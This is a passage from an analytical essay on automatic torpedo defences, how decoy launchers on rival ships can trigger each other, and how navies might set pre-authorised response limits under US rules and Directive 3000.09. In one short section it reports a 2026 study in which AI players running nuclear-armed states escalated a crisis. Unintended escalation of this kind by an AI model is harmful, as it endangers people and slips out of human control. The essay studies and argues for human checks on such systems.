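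Two of the other submarines, B-36 and B-130, used decoys during the crisis, with B-36 releasing false targets at least three times. American officers described these as decoys and false targets in their cables and continued to track both submarines. This suggests that trained crews can recognise a decoy even in a nuclear crisis. But the American crews had been following these submarines for hours, with help from aircraft, whereas the submarine in the invented encounter had a few seconds to respond and relied on a classifier.

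### The automatic gun and USS Missouri

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that reflects radar and can draw a missile away. The frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun, which uses radar to find and shoot at incoming missiles, fired at the chaff, and four of its rounds hit the Missouri. Accounts differ on whether anyone was slightly hurt. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down one of the missiles, and the other fell into the sea.

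This incident shows that one ship's decoy can set off another ship's automatic weapon, even when both belong to the same navy and their crews expect each other to use such equipment. The Missouri's crew could soon find out by radio what had happened and had no reason to shoot back, but neither would be true of a foreign submarine's crew. However, radar and chaff work differently from sonar and acoustic decoys, so a navy cannot use the incident to estimate how often a submarine's defences would respond.

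### Missile submarines and machine speed

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen explained how fighting at sea between NATO and the Soviet Union could turn into nuclear war without either side choosing it. The Soviet navy kept many of its nuclear missile submarines in northern waters near its coast, guarded by attack submarines. NATO would want to sink the attack submarines before they reached its shipping, but its crews could not always tell the two types apart under water and might sink missile submarines as well. Soviet leaders would see their means of retaliation disappearing and could not be sure whether NATO intended it. They might raise the alert level, or consider using the missiles before losing them.

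If Posen is right, a false alarm near a missile submarine is far more dangerous than one near an attack submarine. A ship's crew may not know which type is listening.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that destroying a fleet of missile submarines would be very difficult, because an attacker would have to detect, classify, locate and hit every one at nearly the same time. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors, run down their batteries and cannot send much data through water. The paper treats claims of a "transparent ocean" as exaggerated, but warns that leaders who merely believe their submarines are vulnerable may raise alert levels or allow commanders to launch nuclear weapons on their own authority. Posen's argument depends only on that belief, and a warship that suddenly pings and launches decoys around a missile submarine could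 strengthen it.

Horowitz and his co-authors also worry about speed. They argue that autonomous weapons could interact with an opponent's systems in ways neither side planned, and that automation could leave fewer steps between an incident and serious escalation. They add that some forms of automation help when only one side has them but do harm when both do. Decoy launchers may be an example, since a fast launcher protects a ship from a torpedo, but when both sides have them, the launchers can trigger each other.

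In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre compared this risk to events in the stock market. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down and back up in about half an hour. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has that power over two navies.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems which adapt to one another can create dangerous feedback loops, and that developers still test such systems in isolation. Similarly, the public reports on American torpedo defences describe trials against exercise torpedoes, but none in which a submarine's defences could respond to the ship's. Such a trial would be worthwhile even for equipment without AI, because two systems following fixed rules can also create such a loop.

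A fleet that loses its sensors may also become quicker to respond. Panter and Falcone (2022), in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, expect uncrewed vessels to break down sooner than crewed ones, since nobody on board can hear an odd engine noise or clean a filter. Navies are likely to use these vessels for scouting and hunting submarines, so a fleet could lose the ability to detect what is around it while it still has its missiles. Panter and Falcone argue that its commanders would then feel more vulnerable and might act in self-defence on weaker evidence. Their argument is a forecast, since most of these ships did not exist when they wrote.

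### Wargames with thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examined how autonomous systems might change deterrence. It included a wargame set in a future East Asia, where China confronted the United States and Japan and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. People played the governments and chose how much their machines could do without human approval.

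Some players tried to show the other side that they were determined by giving their machines more freedom. The machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. If real governments behaved like the players, a navy might switch its defences to automatic at the worst point in a crisis, partly for political reasons. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation article that discusses the game concludes that people and machines will have to deter each other, and that machines will have to deter other machines. That would be hard to apply to a decoy launcher, which follows its rules whether or not anyone threatens it.

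The RAND game showed that such a sequence was possible, but a single game cannot show how likely it is. Its designers had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, and its players risked nothing by escalating. Wong and colleagues drew modest conclusions, recommending more wargames, tests of whether new systems might cause escalation, and a study of past cases in which autonomous systems had hit friendly or civilian targets. The Missouri incident would belong in that study.

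Some newer games replace the human players with AI models. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes one in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a military crisis over a disputed border. The paper concludes that nobody knows where AI escalation comes from and that researchers should find out. Until they do, a game in which AI players escalate is weak evidence about real crises, because the cause might be the models' training or the way the researchers described the scenario. It is even weaker evidence about torpedo defences, which do not decide national strategy.

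### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Many scholars doubt that such incidents lead to war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied July 1914, often cited as the classic example of governments losing control of events. He argued that the main governments understood that mobilising their armies would mean war, and went ahead anyway. He was also sceptical that major wars in general begin by accident.

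In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter found that only three of 67 wars between states since 1816 began mainly because one side feared an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War in 1967. If this fear so rarely starts a war, a misheard decoy seems unlikely to start one. Horowitz and his co-authors, who take the risks of automation seriously, know of no accidental war, although they find cases of unintended escalation.

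Leaders can also choose not to escalate after an incident, even a deadly one. South Korea blamed North Korea for sinking the Cheonan but did not go to war over it. In the hypothetical encounter, the exchange of decoys kills no one and sinks no ship. Both governments would have good reason to accept an explanation, especially if they had a hotline.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) sets out the argument that uncertainty about AI may encourage caution, alongside the more familiar fears. Armed forces want equipment that works, and leaders want to control any escalation themselves. In the United States, worries about whether anyone can fully test AI in critical systems have slowed its adoption. Horowitz adds that tired, angry or poorly trained people also make fatal errors, and that software which detects a threat sooner could give them more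 time to think. A better torpedo classifier might give the frigate's officer another minute to decide on counterfire.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects people to remain central to crisis decisions. It concludes that ignorance of the other side's algorithms makes escalation more likely only after fighting has begun. If so, the loop would be less of a problem in a crisis than in a limited war.

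### How well the reassurance applies to torpedo defences

These are good reasons to think that a loop is unlikely to start a major war, but they offer less reassurance that a loop won't sink a submarine. Reiter counted only wars, and a torpedo fired by mistake could kill a hundred people without starting one.

In addition, people made the decisions in almost all the encounters in the historical record, and very few were between two automatic defences. Even if a hundred serious crises had passed without an accidental war, the risk per crisis could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, by the same arithmetic that applies to a trial without false alarms.

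Leaders can choose not to escalate after an incident, but the first torpedo may arrive before they know the incident has begun. They also depend on what the ships report, as US leaders did after the Gulf of Tonkin incident. The frigate and the submarine would each send home a convincing report of being attacked, with recordings to support it.

CSIS's distinction between a crisis and a war is hard to apply here because the two crews may not know which one they are in. In the invented encounter, each crew believes that the fighting has just started, as Savitsky may have believed in 1962.

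Caution about AI is strongest around nuclear weapons. Horowitz and his co-authors expect states to accept more autonomy in conventional weapons, and manufacturers already offer torpedo defences that can respond without human approval. Horowitz's 2026 article identifies a dangerous period early in a technology's life, when people trust it more than its performance justifies. He expects the greatest risk when enthusiasm is high enough for armed forces to deploy a system with unsolved safety problems. Caution may come later, perhaps after an accident. Navies publish so few test results that it is hard to tell which period torpedo defences are in.

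### Evidence that would decide the question

Horowitz writes that researchers lack the evidence to settle the dispute about AI and nuclear stability. For torpedo defences, some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A navy could send one of its submarines to sea with a crew that does not know what a nearby ship will do. The ship would sometimes launch decoys, ping or fire an exercise torpedo, and sometimes do nothing. Observers would record what the submarine's software reported, what the crew believed and whether either responded.

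The navy would need about 150 trials with no reaction from the submarine to show, with 95% confidence, that a quiet response provokes one less than 2% of the time. It should repeat some of the trials after giving the crew a false warning, as in tests of classifiers. The result would still apply mainly to that navy's own submarines. It would be most useful for ruling responses out, because a decoy that regularly alarms a friendly crew should not be part of an automatic system in a crisis.

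Researchers could use records of real encounters to check the figures against how foreign crews reacted. Two navies could compare their logs of the same night, even years later, to find out how often a false alarm on one side had alarmed the other. Historians have done some of this for 1962 because former officers on both sides talked and archives opened. Even a few recent cases would help show whether the 5%, 30% and 50% figures are far too high or far too low.

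Wargames could help isolate the effect of automation. Researchers would run the same crisis many times with different players, giving half the groups defences that respond automatically and half defences that wait for a person's approval. If escalation were equally common in both halves, there would seem to be less reason to worry about machine speed, at least in that kind of crisis. If it were much more common with automatic defences, the researchers could delay the automatic responses by increasing amounts to see how much delay removed the difference.

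## Deciding in advance what the system may do by itself

Navies have to send ships into crises without waiting for such trials, but they can set pre-authorised response limits first. These are rules on which responses a system or crew may make without asking, and where, when and how often. Ultra Maritime's sales page *Torpedo Defense Systems* advertises "automated deployment of soft- and hard-kill countermeasures". A navy that buys such a system has to decide whether to let it launch a weapon by itself.

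### Eight responses to a torpedo alarm

The table ranks eight responses, roughly by how much harm they do when there is no torpedo.

| Response | What it protects | Can the crew undo it? | What the other side may perceive | Harm if the contact is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The crew's time to react | Yes | Nothing | Tired crew, less trust in the next alarm |
| Turn away | The ship, if the turn suits the torpedo | Yes, within minutes | A warship turning hard and speeding up | Risk of collision, and noise in the ship's own sonar |
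| Towed decoy | The ship, against homing torpedoes | Yes, by switching it off | A new noise close to the ship | Little |
| Launched decoys | The ship, against homing torpedoes | No, they run until the battery dies | Splashes and a noise that may resemble a torpedo | Fewer decoys left, and a frightened submarine |
| Counter-pulse | The ship, against a torpedo or sonar that pings | Only by stopping further pulses | Jamming, or a ship preparing to fight | Interference with a harmless sonar |
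| Active sonar search | Nearby ships, by finding the attacker | No, the ping has revealed the ship | A search before an attack | A frightened submarine that knows where the ship is |
| Anti-torpedo torpedo | The ship, by destroying the torpedo | Usually not | A torpedo in the water | A wasted weapon, a destroyed drone or a mistaken reply |
| Counterfire | Mainly against a second torpedo | Usually not | An attack | The death of a crew that had not attacked |

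The order is approximate, since a hard turn in a crowded strait could sink a fishing boat, which is much worse than wasting a decoy. But a crew can switch off a towed decoy as soon as somebody recognises the motorboat, whereas a limit on launched decoys has to take effect before the launch.

Even mild responses, such as turning or using a decoy, can endanger the ship. In a 2000 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Vining, a retired US Navy captain, warned that a ship that makes the wrong turn for the type of torpedo will probably get hit. A correct turn made at the wrong time is also dangerous. A towed decoy makes the ship less manoeuvrable. A launched decoy may interfere with the ship's sensors, so launching one in response to a false alarm could hide a real torpedo a few minutes later. No decoy can distract a torpedo that runs straight, and Vining wrote that every successful torpedo attack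 on a ship since the Second World War had used simple torpedoes, running straight or in a set pattern.

He also distinguished between countering the "arrow", which is the torpedo, and the "archer", which is the submarine that fired it. If an anti-torpedo torpedo is launched when there is no incoming torpedo, it will probably hit nothing, although Ross (2023), in *Running and Hiding Are No Longer Options*, points out that underwater drones increasingly resemble torpedoes in size and speed. Counterfire is aimed at the submarine, which has people on board. It cannot stop a torpedo already on its way, but it may make the crew stop guiding that torpedo or keep them from firing another.

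Limits should describe what a device does, because names can mislead. Ross describes TorBuster, an Israeli submarine decoy that carries an explosive charge to disable the torpedo it attracts. An order that allowed the system to launch "decoys", without further detail, would also allow it to launch explosives.

### When acting is worth the cost of a false alarm

Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $F$ the cost of acting on a false alarm, and $M$ the loss that acting would avert in a real attack. Acting is better on average when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

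$$pM > (1-p)F \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

$F$ and $M$ have to be in the same unit. The following table uses invented figures, and one unit is the harm done by switching on a towed decoy needlessly. The last two columns apply the rule to the fleet's alarms, of which 0.6% are real in the crisis and 38% in the war.

| Response | F | M | Act above | Crisis, 0.6% | War, 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
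| Towed decoy | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| Launched decoys | 2.5 | 1,000 | 0.25% | Act | Act |
| Anti-torpedo torpedo | 50 | 800 | 5.9% | Don't act | Act |
| Counterfire | 2,000 | 500 | 80% | Don't act | Don't act |

Switching on the towed decoy at every alarm makes sense even though more than 99% of the alarms in the crisis are false, because each mistake does little harm. Firing back at every alarm in the crisis would mean about 160 shots in response to false alarms for each shot in response to a real one. Even in the war, most of the shots would be in response to false alarms.

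The expected loss of 2.5 units for launching decoys includes the risk of a loop between two defences. In the earlier example, one false alarm had a 0.075% chance of leading through such a loop to counterfire. If counterfire counts as a loss of 2,000 units, that risk adds 1.5 units to the one unit for the decoys. If the navy forbids counterfire on an alarm alone, most of that 1.5 disappears, so a strict limit on the most dangerous response makes a milder one safer to automate. The estimate leaves out the chance that the submarine fires first, which could cause a greater loss.

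The rule works on averages, and some officials will not accept an average when one possible outcome is nuclear war. They can set $F$ so high that the threshold approaches 100%, which effectively bans automatic action. This is reasonable if they do it only for responses that could plausibly lead to nuclear war, and not for an alert.

### Who should set the costs, and what happens if they are wrong

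The government should set $F$ for any response that uses a weapon, because the whole country bears the consequences of attacking another state's submarine. The naval command is better placed to estimate $M$ from trials. The captain knows the local conditions and should be able to tighten the limits but not loosen them. The manufacturer should set neither figure, since it has an interest in selling automation.

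Few ministers will want to put a number on a sunken submarine, but they may find it easier to compare mistakes. With the invented figures, they would accept up to 1,000 false activations of the towed decoy for each real attack. For counterfire, they would require at least four right shots for every wrong one. Only the ratio matters, so doubling both figures would not change the decision.

The margin for error depends on the response. In the crisis, the odds that an alarm is real are about 1 to 160, so the towed decoy remains worthwhile unless a false activation causes a loss of more than about six units or the decoy averts a loss of less than 160. Launched decoys have a smaller margin, and the answer changes if $F$ is too low by a factor of two and a half.

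$M$ is the ship's value multiplied by how much the response reduces the chance of losing it, so it is easy to overestimate $M$ by using the ship's full value. If the ship is worth 5,000 units and launched decoys reduce the chance of its loss by 20 percentage points, $M$ is 1,000. If they reduce it by only two points, $M$ is 100 and the threshold rises to 2.4%, so the system should not launch them automatically in the crisis. Ross thinks that modern torpedoes are making decoys increasingly ineffective. Public trials do not show whether the true reduction is closer to 20 points or to two.

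The ban on counterfire in the crisis is much more secure. $F$ would have to fall from 2,000 to about three before the rule allowed it. In the war, $F$ would only have to fall to about 310, and it might, because an enemy submarine is then a lawful target whether or not it has fired. The main harms from a mistake are then wasted weapons and the risk of hitting a friendly or neutral submarine, as HMS Triton's crew did in 1939. With $F$ at 200, the threshold is 29%, and the rule would allow counterfire on a wartime alarm.

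A navy therefore needs separate settings for a crisis and a war, and a named authority to decide which apply. Otherwise one frightened watch officer can switch the system to its wartime settings and risk starting a war.

$M$ also shrinks as the crew acts. Once the ship has turned away and switched on its towed decoy, only the remaining danger is a reason to fire an interceptor. The rule also compares acting only with doing nothing, and not with waiting. A crew with minutes to spare, like the frigate's in the invented encounter, can use one of them to collect evidence without losing much protection.

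### Limits that a navy can set

An area limit restricts where an automatic response may happen. A navy might let the system launch decoys by itself in the open ocean but require an officer's approval near another state's missile submarines. This requires an accurate position, and a ship that has strayed out of position, as HMS Oxley had, will apply the wrong rule. Another kind of area limit restricts how far an interceptor may travel from the ship, which protects vessels beyond that distance.

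A time limit can set a minimum delay as well as a maximum. The frigate's system launched decoys three seconds after the alarm. A better rule would let the system respond by itself only if the torpedo could arrive before an officer had time to answer. The rule also has to cover cases where the distance to the torpedo is unknown, as it often is with passive sonar.

Capping the number of automatic launches stops one noisy contact from emptying the launcher. If every false alarm in the crisis released two decoys, the 20 ships would use about 29 decoys in the month. A cap also interrupts a loop, because with a limit of one automatic launch an hour, the frigate would have needed somebody's approval to launch its second set of decoys at second 21.

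It is essential to restrict the types of target a weapon may attack. An interceptor might be allowed to attack torpedoes but nothing that could have people on board. This limit is only as reliable as the classifier that applies it, so the system should not fire on a contact it has labelled "unknown".

Every permission should also have an expiry. A captain might allow automatic launches while the ship passes through a strait, and that permission would end when the ship leaves or after 48 hours. Without an expiry, a permission given at the height of a crisis can stay in force for months after people have forgotten it. Submarines need a default for when a permission expires and they cannot contact headquarters, and in a crisis the cautious default is manual control.

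If the system returns to manual control after one use, the machine handles the first seconds and a person makes the next decision. This suits torpedo defence well because the first response usually gives the crew more time. But a submarine may fire two torpedoes, so in a war the navy could allow a second automatic launch and accept the higher risk of a loop.

Combined, the limits for the 20 ships might look like this:

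| Response | Crisis | War |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Automatic | Automatic |
| Turn away | Software recommends, watch officer orders | The same |
| Towed decoy | Automatic | Automatic |
| Launched decoys | Automatic once, only if there is no time to ask | Automatic twice |
| Counter-pulse | Automatic against a torpedo's ping, never against a ship's sonar | Automatic against a torpedo's ping |
| Active sonar search | Captain decides | Captain decides |
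| Anti-torpedo torpedo | Captain approves each launch | Automatic once, close to the ship |
| Counterfire | Captain decides, never on an alarm alone | Captain decides, with other evidence of an attack |

### The arguments for loose and tight limits

The main argument for loose limits is that hesitation can be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 of its crew. The ship had a Phalanx gun that could have fired by itself, but nobody had put it in automatic mode. In July 1988 the crew of another American warship, USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Both incidents happened in the Persian Gulf within 14 months, and a navy that learns from only one of them will make its limits too loose or too strict.

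Vining argued that torpedoes leave even less room for delay than missiles do, because sound is so much slower than radar waves. A 40-knot torpedo moves about 14 metres for every kilometre its sound travels to the ship, while a missile at three times the speed of sound moves about three millimetres for every kilometre its radar echo travels. The lag matters a great deal for aiming an interceptor, but it is a weaker argument for launching decoys without human approval, since a torpedo 8 km away moves only about 110 metres before its sound reaches the crew.

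We can measure the harm from delay in the same units. Suppose that waiting 30 seconds for an officer reduces the loss averted by 400 units, and that the officer recognises every false alarm, which is a generous assumption. The table shows the average loss incurred and averted per alarm.

| Response | Crisis: cost of waiting | Crisis: saved by waiting | War: cost of waiting | War: saved by waiting |
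|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched decoys | 2.5 | 2.5 | 154 | 1.5 |
| Anti-torpedo torpedo | 2.5 | 50 | 154 | 31 |

In the crisis, waiting makes no difference on average for decoys and is clearly better for the interceptor. In the war, waiting is worse for both. The argument for loose limits is therefore good in a war, but in a crisis only for responses that do little harm.

Supporters of loose limits also appeal to the crew's right to defend itself. A limit on an automatic system does not take that right away if the captain can still order the response by hand. But the crew cannot use the right if the manual procedure takes longer than a torpedo needs to arrive, so navies should time the procedure at sea before they rely on it.

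Losing an uncrewed ship costs money and may remove an important sensor, but it kills no one. $M$ is therefore smaller than for a crewed ship facing the same alarm, so the limits on what the system may do by itself should be tighter.

### Self-defence in the American rules

The main American text is the Standing Rules of Engagement of 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with many passages blacked out. As Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* explains, commanders adapt these rules to each theatre and mission, sometimes through as many as nine levels of command. A limit on a decoy launcher would be set near the bottom of that chain and have to be consistent with the rules set at every level above.

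Under the standing rules, unit commanders always keep the "inherent right and obligation" to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others it has chosen to protect, including force that obstructs its forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Commanders at any level may judge whether force is imminent from all the facts known at the time, and it need not be immediate.

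A torpedo alarm is only evidence of a hostile act. A captain should know how often the system is wrong, both across the fleet and on his own ship.

Three further principles apply to self-defence:

- De-escalation: if time and circumstances permit, the crew should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw or stop.
- Necessity: force is permissible while the other side continues its hostile acts or still shows hostile intent.
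- Proportionality: the response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is required.

Each of these is difficult to automate for counterfire. A program can calculate a bearing, but it has little basis for judging whether a silent submarine is preparing another shot or trying to leave. The rules leave commanders to identify hostile intent using their "best judgment" rather than a checklist, and the Pentagon blacked out most of the maritime examples.

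The section on aircraft is more helpful. Under it, crews should consider whether an aircraft is hard to identify, in distress, lost or uncrewed before using force in self-defence. A navy could adapt this list for submarines by adding whether the contact is a whale or a decoy.

The rules deliberately let commanders use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a specific rule restricts it or reserves the decision for someone higher up. If nobody writes a limit for an automatic launcher, a captain may be free to leave it on automatic. Commanders can impose tighter limits, but they have to notify the defense secretary when they restrict rules that he has approved. This keeps him informed, but it may also discourage cautious commanders from adding limits.

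Some military lawyers do not think self-defence is the right basis for so many decisions. Corn, in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense*, called for recalibrating the standing rules and stressed the public authority behind military force. In torpedo defence, the distinction between self-defence and public authority matters most with counterfire. A captain who fires at a foreign submarine protects his crew, but he also commits his country to an act it will have to justify.

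In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the International Court of Justice considered a claim of self-defence by the United States, which had attacked Iranian platforms after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. The court put the burden of proof on the United States and found that it had not proved Iran responsible for either incident. It called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". By that standard, a sonar bearing would be a weak justification for counterfire, because even detecting a real torpedo does not show which state fired it.

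### Identifying a target under the law of naval warfare

Once an armed conflict has begun, the law of naval warfare applies to attacks. The best-known summary is the *San Remo Manual* of 1994, in which experts restated the existing law. People who plan or carry out an attack must take all feasible measures to find out whether anything other than a military objective is in the area, and then to limit the attack to military objectives. Submarines follow the same rules as surface ships.

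What counts as "feasible" depends on the situation. A crew with a torpedo 80 seconds away cannot send an aircraft to check the contact, but a navy with months to plan can reasonably do more, such as testing its classifier on whales and neutral submarines before letting it influence a shot. A commander who leaves a launcher on automatic has made part of the decision earlier, when more checks were possible.

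The similarly named *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* is instead a drafting guide that any nation may use, and it has no legal force of its own. The British naval officer Cole and several co-authors prepared it over a three-year project, drawing on workshops and multinational exercises. It covers the positioning of forces and the use of particular equipment as well as the use of force. This wider scope is useful here because a sonar ping or a launched decoy can alarm a submarine's crew without being force in any ordinary sense.

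To draft such rules, lawyers have to understand the weapons and their constraints, and operators have to understand the law, according to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for US Army lawyers. For an automatic torpedo defence, the drafting group should also include an engineer who knows what the software does when its data are missing.

### Allies with different limits

A use-of-force manual that the Canadian Forces used in the 2000s applied to all their members on an operation, including those in a coalition unless otherwise specified. It required operational-level commanders to know what the government intended. American ships under multinational control may follow the coalition's rules if the defense secretary authorises it, but they keep their own right of self-defence. If the two sets of rules seem to conflict on self-defence, the ships keep following the American rules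 until the chain of command resolves the conflict.

A Canadian frigate and an American destroyer could therefore sail together with different limits on what their systems may do automatically. If the destroyer launched decoys automatically, the frigate's system might classify the decoys' noise as an attack, much as USS Jarrett's gun fired at another ship's chaff in 1991. Allies can keep their separate legal positions and still agree on one table of limits for a joint patrol.

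British policy addresses automation more directly. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People could exercise this control by supervising the system in real time or by setting its limits in advance. The policy does not specify a maximum number of shots or when the authorisation expires, so the Royal Navy still has to decide both.

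### Directive 3000.09 and supervised defences

The Department of Defense sets American policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which it revised in January 2023. One aim of the directive is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. If the weapon is operator-supervised, a person can also stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

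Senior US defence officials have to review an autonomous weapon before development and deployment unless it is exempt, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive*. One exemption, for local defence, covers operator-supervised systems that protect a crewed ship or base from very fast or very numerous attacks, as long as the systems select objects and not people as targets. The 2023 version of the directive has a similar exemption for defending uncrewed vessels.

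An automatic interceptor would probably qualify if an operator could actually stop it in time. Automatic counterfire would not, because a shot at a crewed submarine does not intercept anything. Acoustic decoys and sonar pings destroy nothing, so they probably fall outside a directive about weapons. An automatic decoy launch can therefore start a loop, a risk that nobody has reviewed under the directive. A navy could close this gap by reviewing all eight responses together.

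CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly recommends treating the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system in its own right. A review of torpedo defences would then cover the alarm threshold and the classifier as well as the launcher. This is sensible because most of the errors described so far happened before anyone fired.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a passage quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise human judgement. Commanders remain personally accountable for their obligations under the memorandum, according to Small Wars Journal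 (2026). It would be hard to justify holding a captain accountable for an automatic launch if he had no power to tighten the system's limits.

The revision was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned that people often confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The revision was due by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so anyone relying on the local-defence exemption should check for a newer text.

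The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person approves every shot. Under the exemption, a supervised interceptor can fire first and leave the operator to stop it. The requirement is easily confused with a stricter one. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official speaking to reporters describes the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been "in the loop".

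### What Hegseth's remarks changed

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denounced "stupid rules of engagement" before generals and admirals in September 2025. At a briefing on 2 March 2026, he promised that no such rules would apply in the war with Iran. The public record shows real changes in the armed forces since he took office, but none to the self-defence rules for how a ship responds to a torpedo alarm.

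The clearest change to the use of force concerns air strikes and special operations raids, where Hegseth widened the range of people American forces may target, according to a CBS report relayed in The Week's *Trump's military makeover*. Human Rights Watch, in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), also accuses his department of weakening the posts and procedures that help forces comply with the laws of war. If fewer lawyers are available to review response limits, that could also affect torpedo defences, though less directly.

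The New Republic's *The Most Chilling Detail in the U.S. Attack* (2026) linked the sinking of the Iranian frigate Dena on 4 March to Hegseth's contempt for such rules. The ship was returning from an exercise that had required participants to carry no ammunition, and Iran's ambassador to India called it unarmed. The sinking is weak evidence that the rules have changed. Under the 2005 text, once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, American forces need not wait for it to commit a hostile act. An enemy warship is also a lawful target in an armed conflict, even if it carries no ammunition. The old rules could therefore have allowed the attack, though it may have been unwise or unnecessary.

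A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 orders faster approval of defences against drones and requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using them. Legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than ten days after the reviewers receive the information they need. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. Weighing the risk of delay is consistent with the calculation for waiting above, as long as commanders also weigh the harm from a false alarm.

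Senior leaders have not all taken the same tone. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Admiral Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, reminded his commanders of their duty to protect civilians. His spokesman called the memo a general reminder.

Each theatre's rules are secret, so Hegseth could have loosened the ones for torpedo defence without the public knowing. Even if the written rules have not changed, a captain may leave the launcher on automatic because he thinks his superiors will punish him more for hesitating than for firing in error.

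## What a human can confirm in the minutes available

Several of the response limits in the example depend on a captain's approval. Human confirmation means that a person must check and confirm an alarm before the ship carries out a given response. This only helps if that person has enough time and useful information to check.

### The time budget

A torpedo first heard at distance $D$ reaches the ship after

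$$t = \frac{D}{v_t - v_s}$$

where $v_t$ is the torpedo's speed and $v_s$ is the speed at which the ship is moving directly away from it. A 50-knot torpedo covers about 25.7 metres a second, so from 5 km it reaches a stationary ship in about 3.2 minutes. If the ship is already running directly away at 25 knots, the torpedo needs about 6.5 minutes and has to travel 10 km, by which time it may have run out of energy. A ship sailing towards the torpedo at 15 knots has only two and a half minutes.

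Few ships will already be pointing away from the torpedo. If a crew needs a minute to turn and speed up, and the ship gains no distance during that minute, the torpedo arrives after about five and a half minutes. Turning away at once gains more than two minutes over staying still, which an officer can use to check the alarm before approving anything more dangerous.

The equipment uses up part of the available time. Navies keep most of these timings secret, so the table uses invented ones. In the table, the software sounds the alarm 20 seconds after first detecting the torpedo, and each response has to start a certain time before the torpedo arrives. The last three columns show how many seconds remain for a person aboard a stationary ship to check the alarm.

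| Response | Must start before arrival | Heard at 2 km | Heard at 5 km | Heard at 8 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed decoy | 15 s | 43 s | 159 s | 276 s |
| Launched decoys | 30 s | 28 s | 144 s | 261 s |
| Anti-torpedo torpedo | 40 s | 18 s | 134 s | 251 s |
| Turn away | 90 s | Too late | 84 s | 201 s |

The table has no row for counterfire because firing back cannot stop a torpedo already on its way. The only reason to fire back quickly is the possibility of a second shot, so there is nearly always time to check first.

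Suppose a proper check takes 40 seconds: 10 to read the alarm, 20 to look at the radar and ask the bridge, and 10 to decide and give the order. Every response leaves enough time for this check when the torpedo is first heard at 5 km or more, but launched decoys and the interceptor do not at 2 km. The example's crisis limits require the captain to approve each interceptor, so a ship that first hears a torpedo at 2 km would in practice have to do without one. A navy that finds this unacceptable can allow automatic launches at short range, but some of them will be at motorboats.

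With passive sonar, the officer often doesn't know which column applies. The software could still estimate the earliest plausible time the torpedo could arrive and display how many seconds remain before each response becomes useless. The crew can switch on the towed decoy and turn while the officer checks the alarm. A hard turn fills the ship's own sonar with noise, so the system should save the last minute of sound before the turn for an operator to replay.

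### What makes a check useful

A useful check relies on evidence that did not come from the alarm. In the invented encounter, the frigate's software classified a motorboat as a torpedo. Radar can detect a motorboat but not a torpedo under water, so an officer who checked the radar along both possible bearings might have found the boat within seconds. Rechecking the sonar display would have shown the same noise with the same label. Finding the boat on radar would not have ruled out a torpedo on the same bearing, but it would have provided an innocent explanation for the noise.

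The officer also needs a question they can answer from this evidence. "Confirm launch?" encourages the officer to say yes. A better question is "Could anything else on bearing 060 or 120 be making this noise?", because it prompts the officer to check the radar and makes clear that a yes counts against launching.

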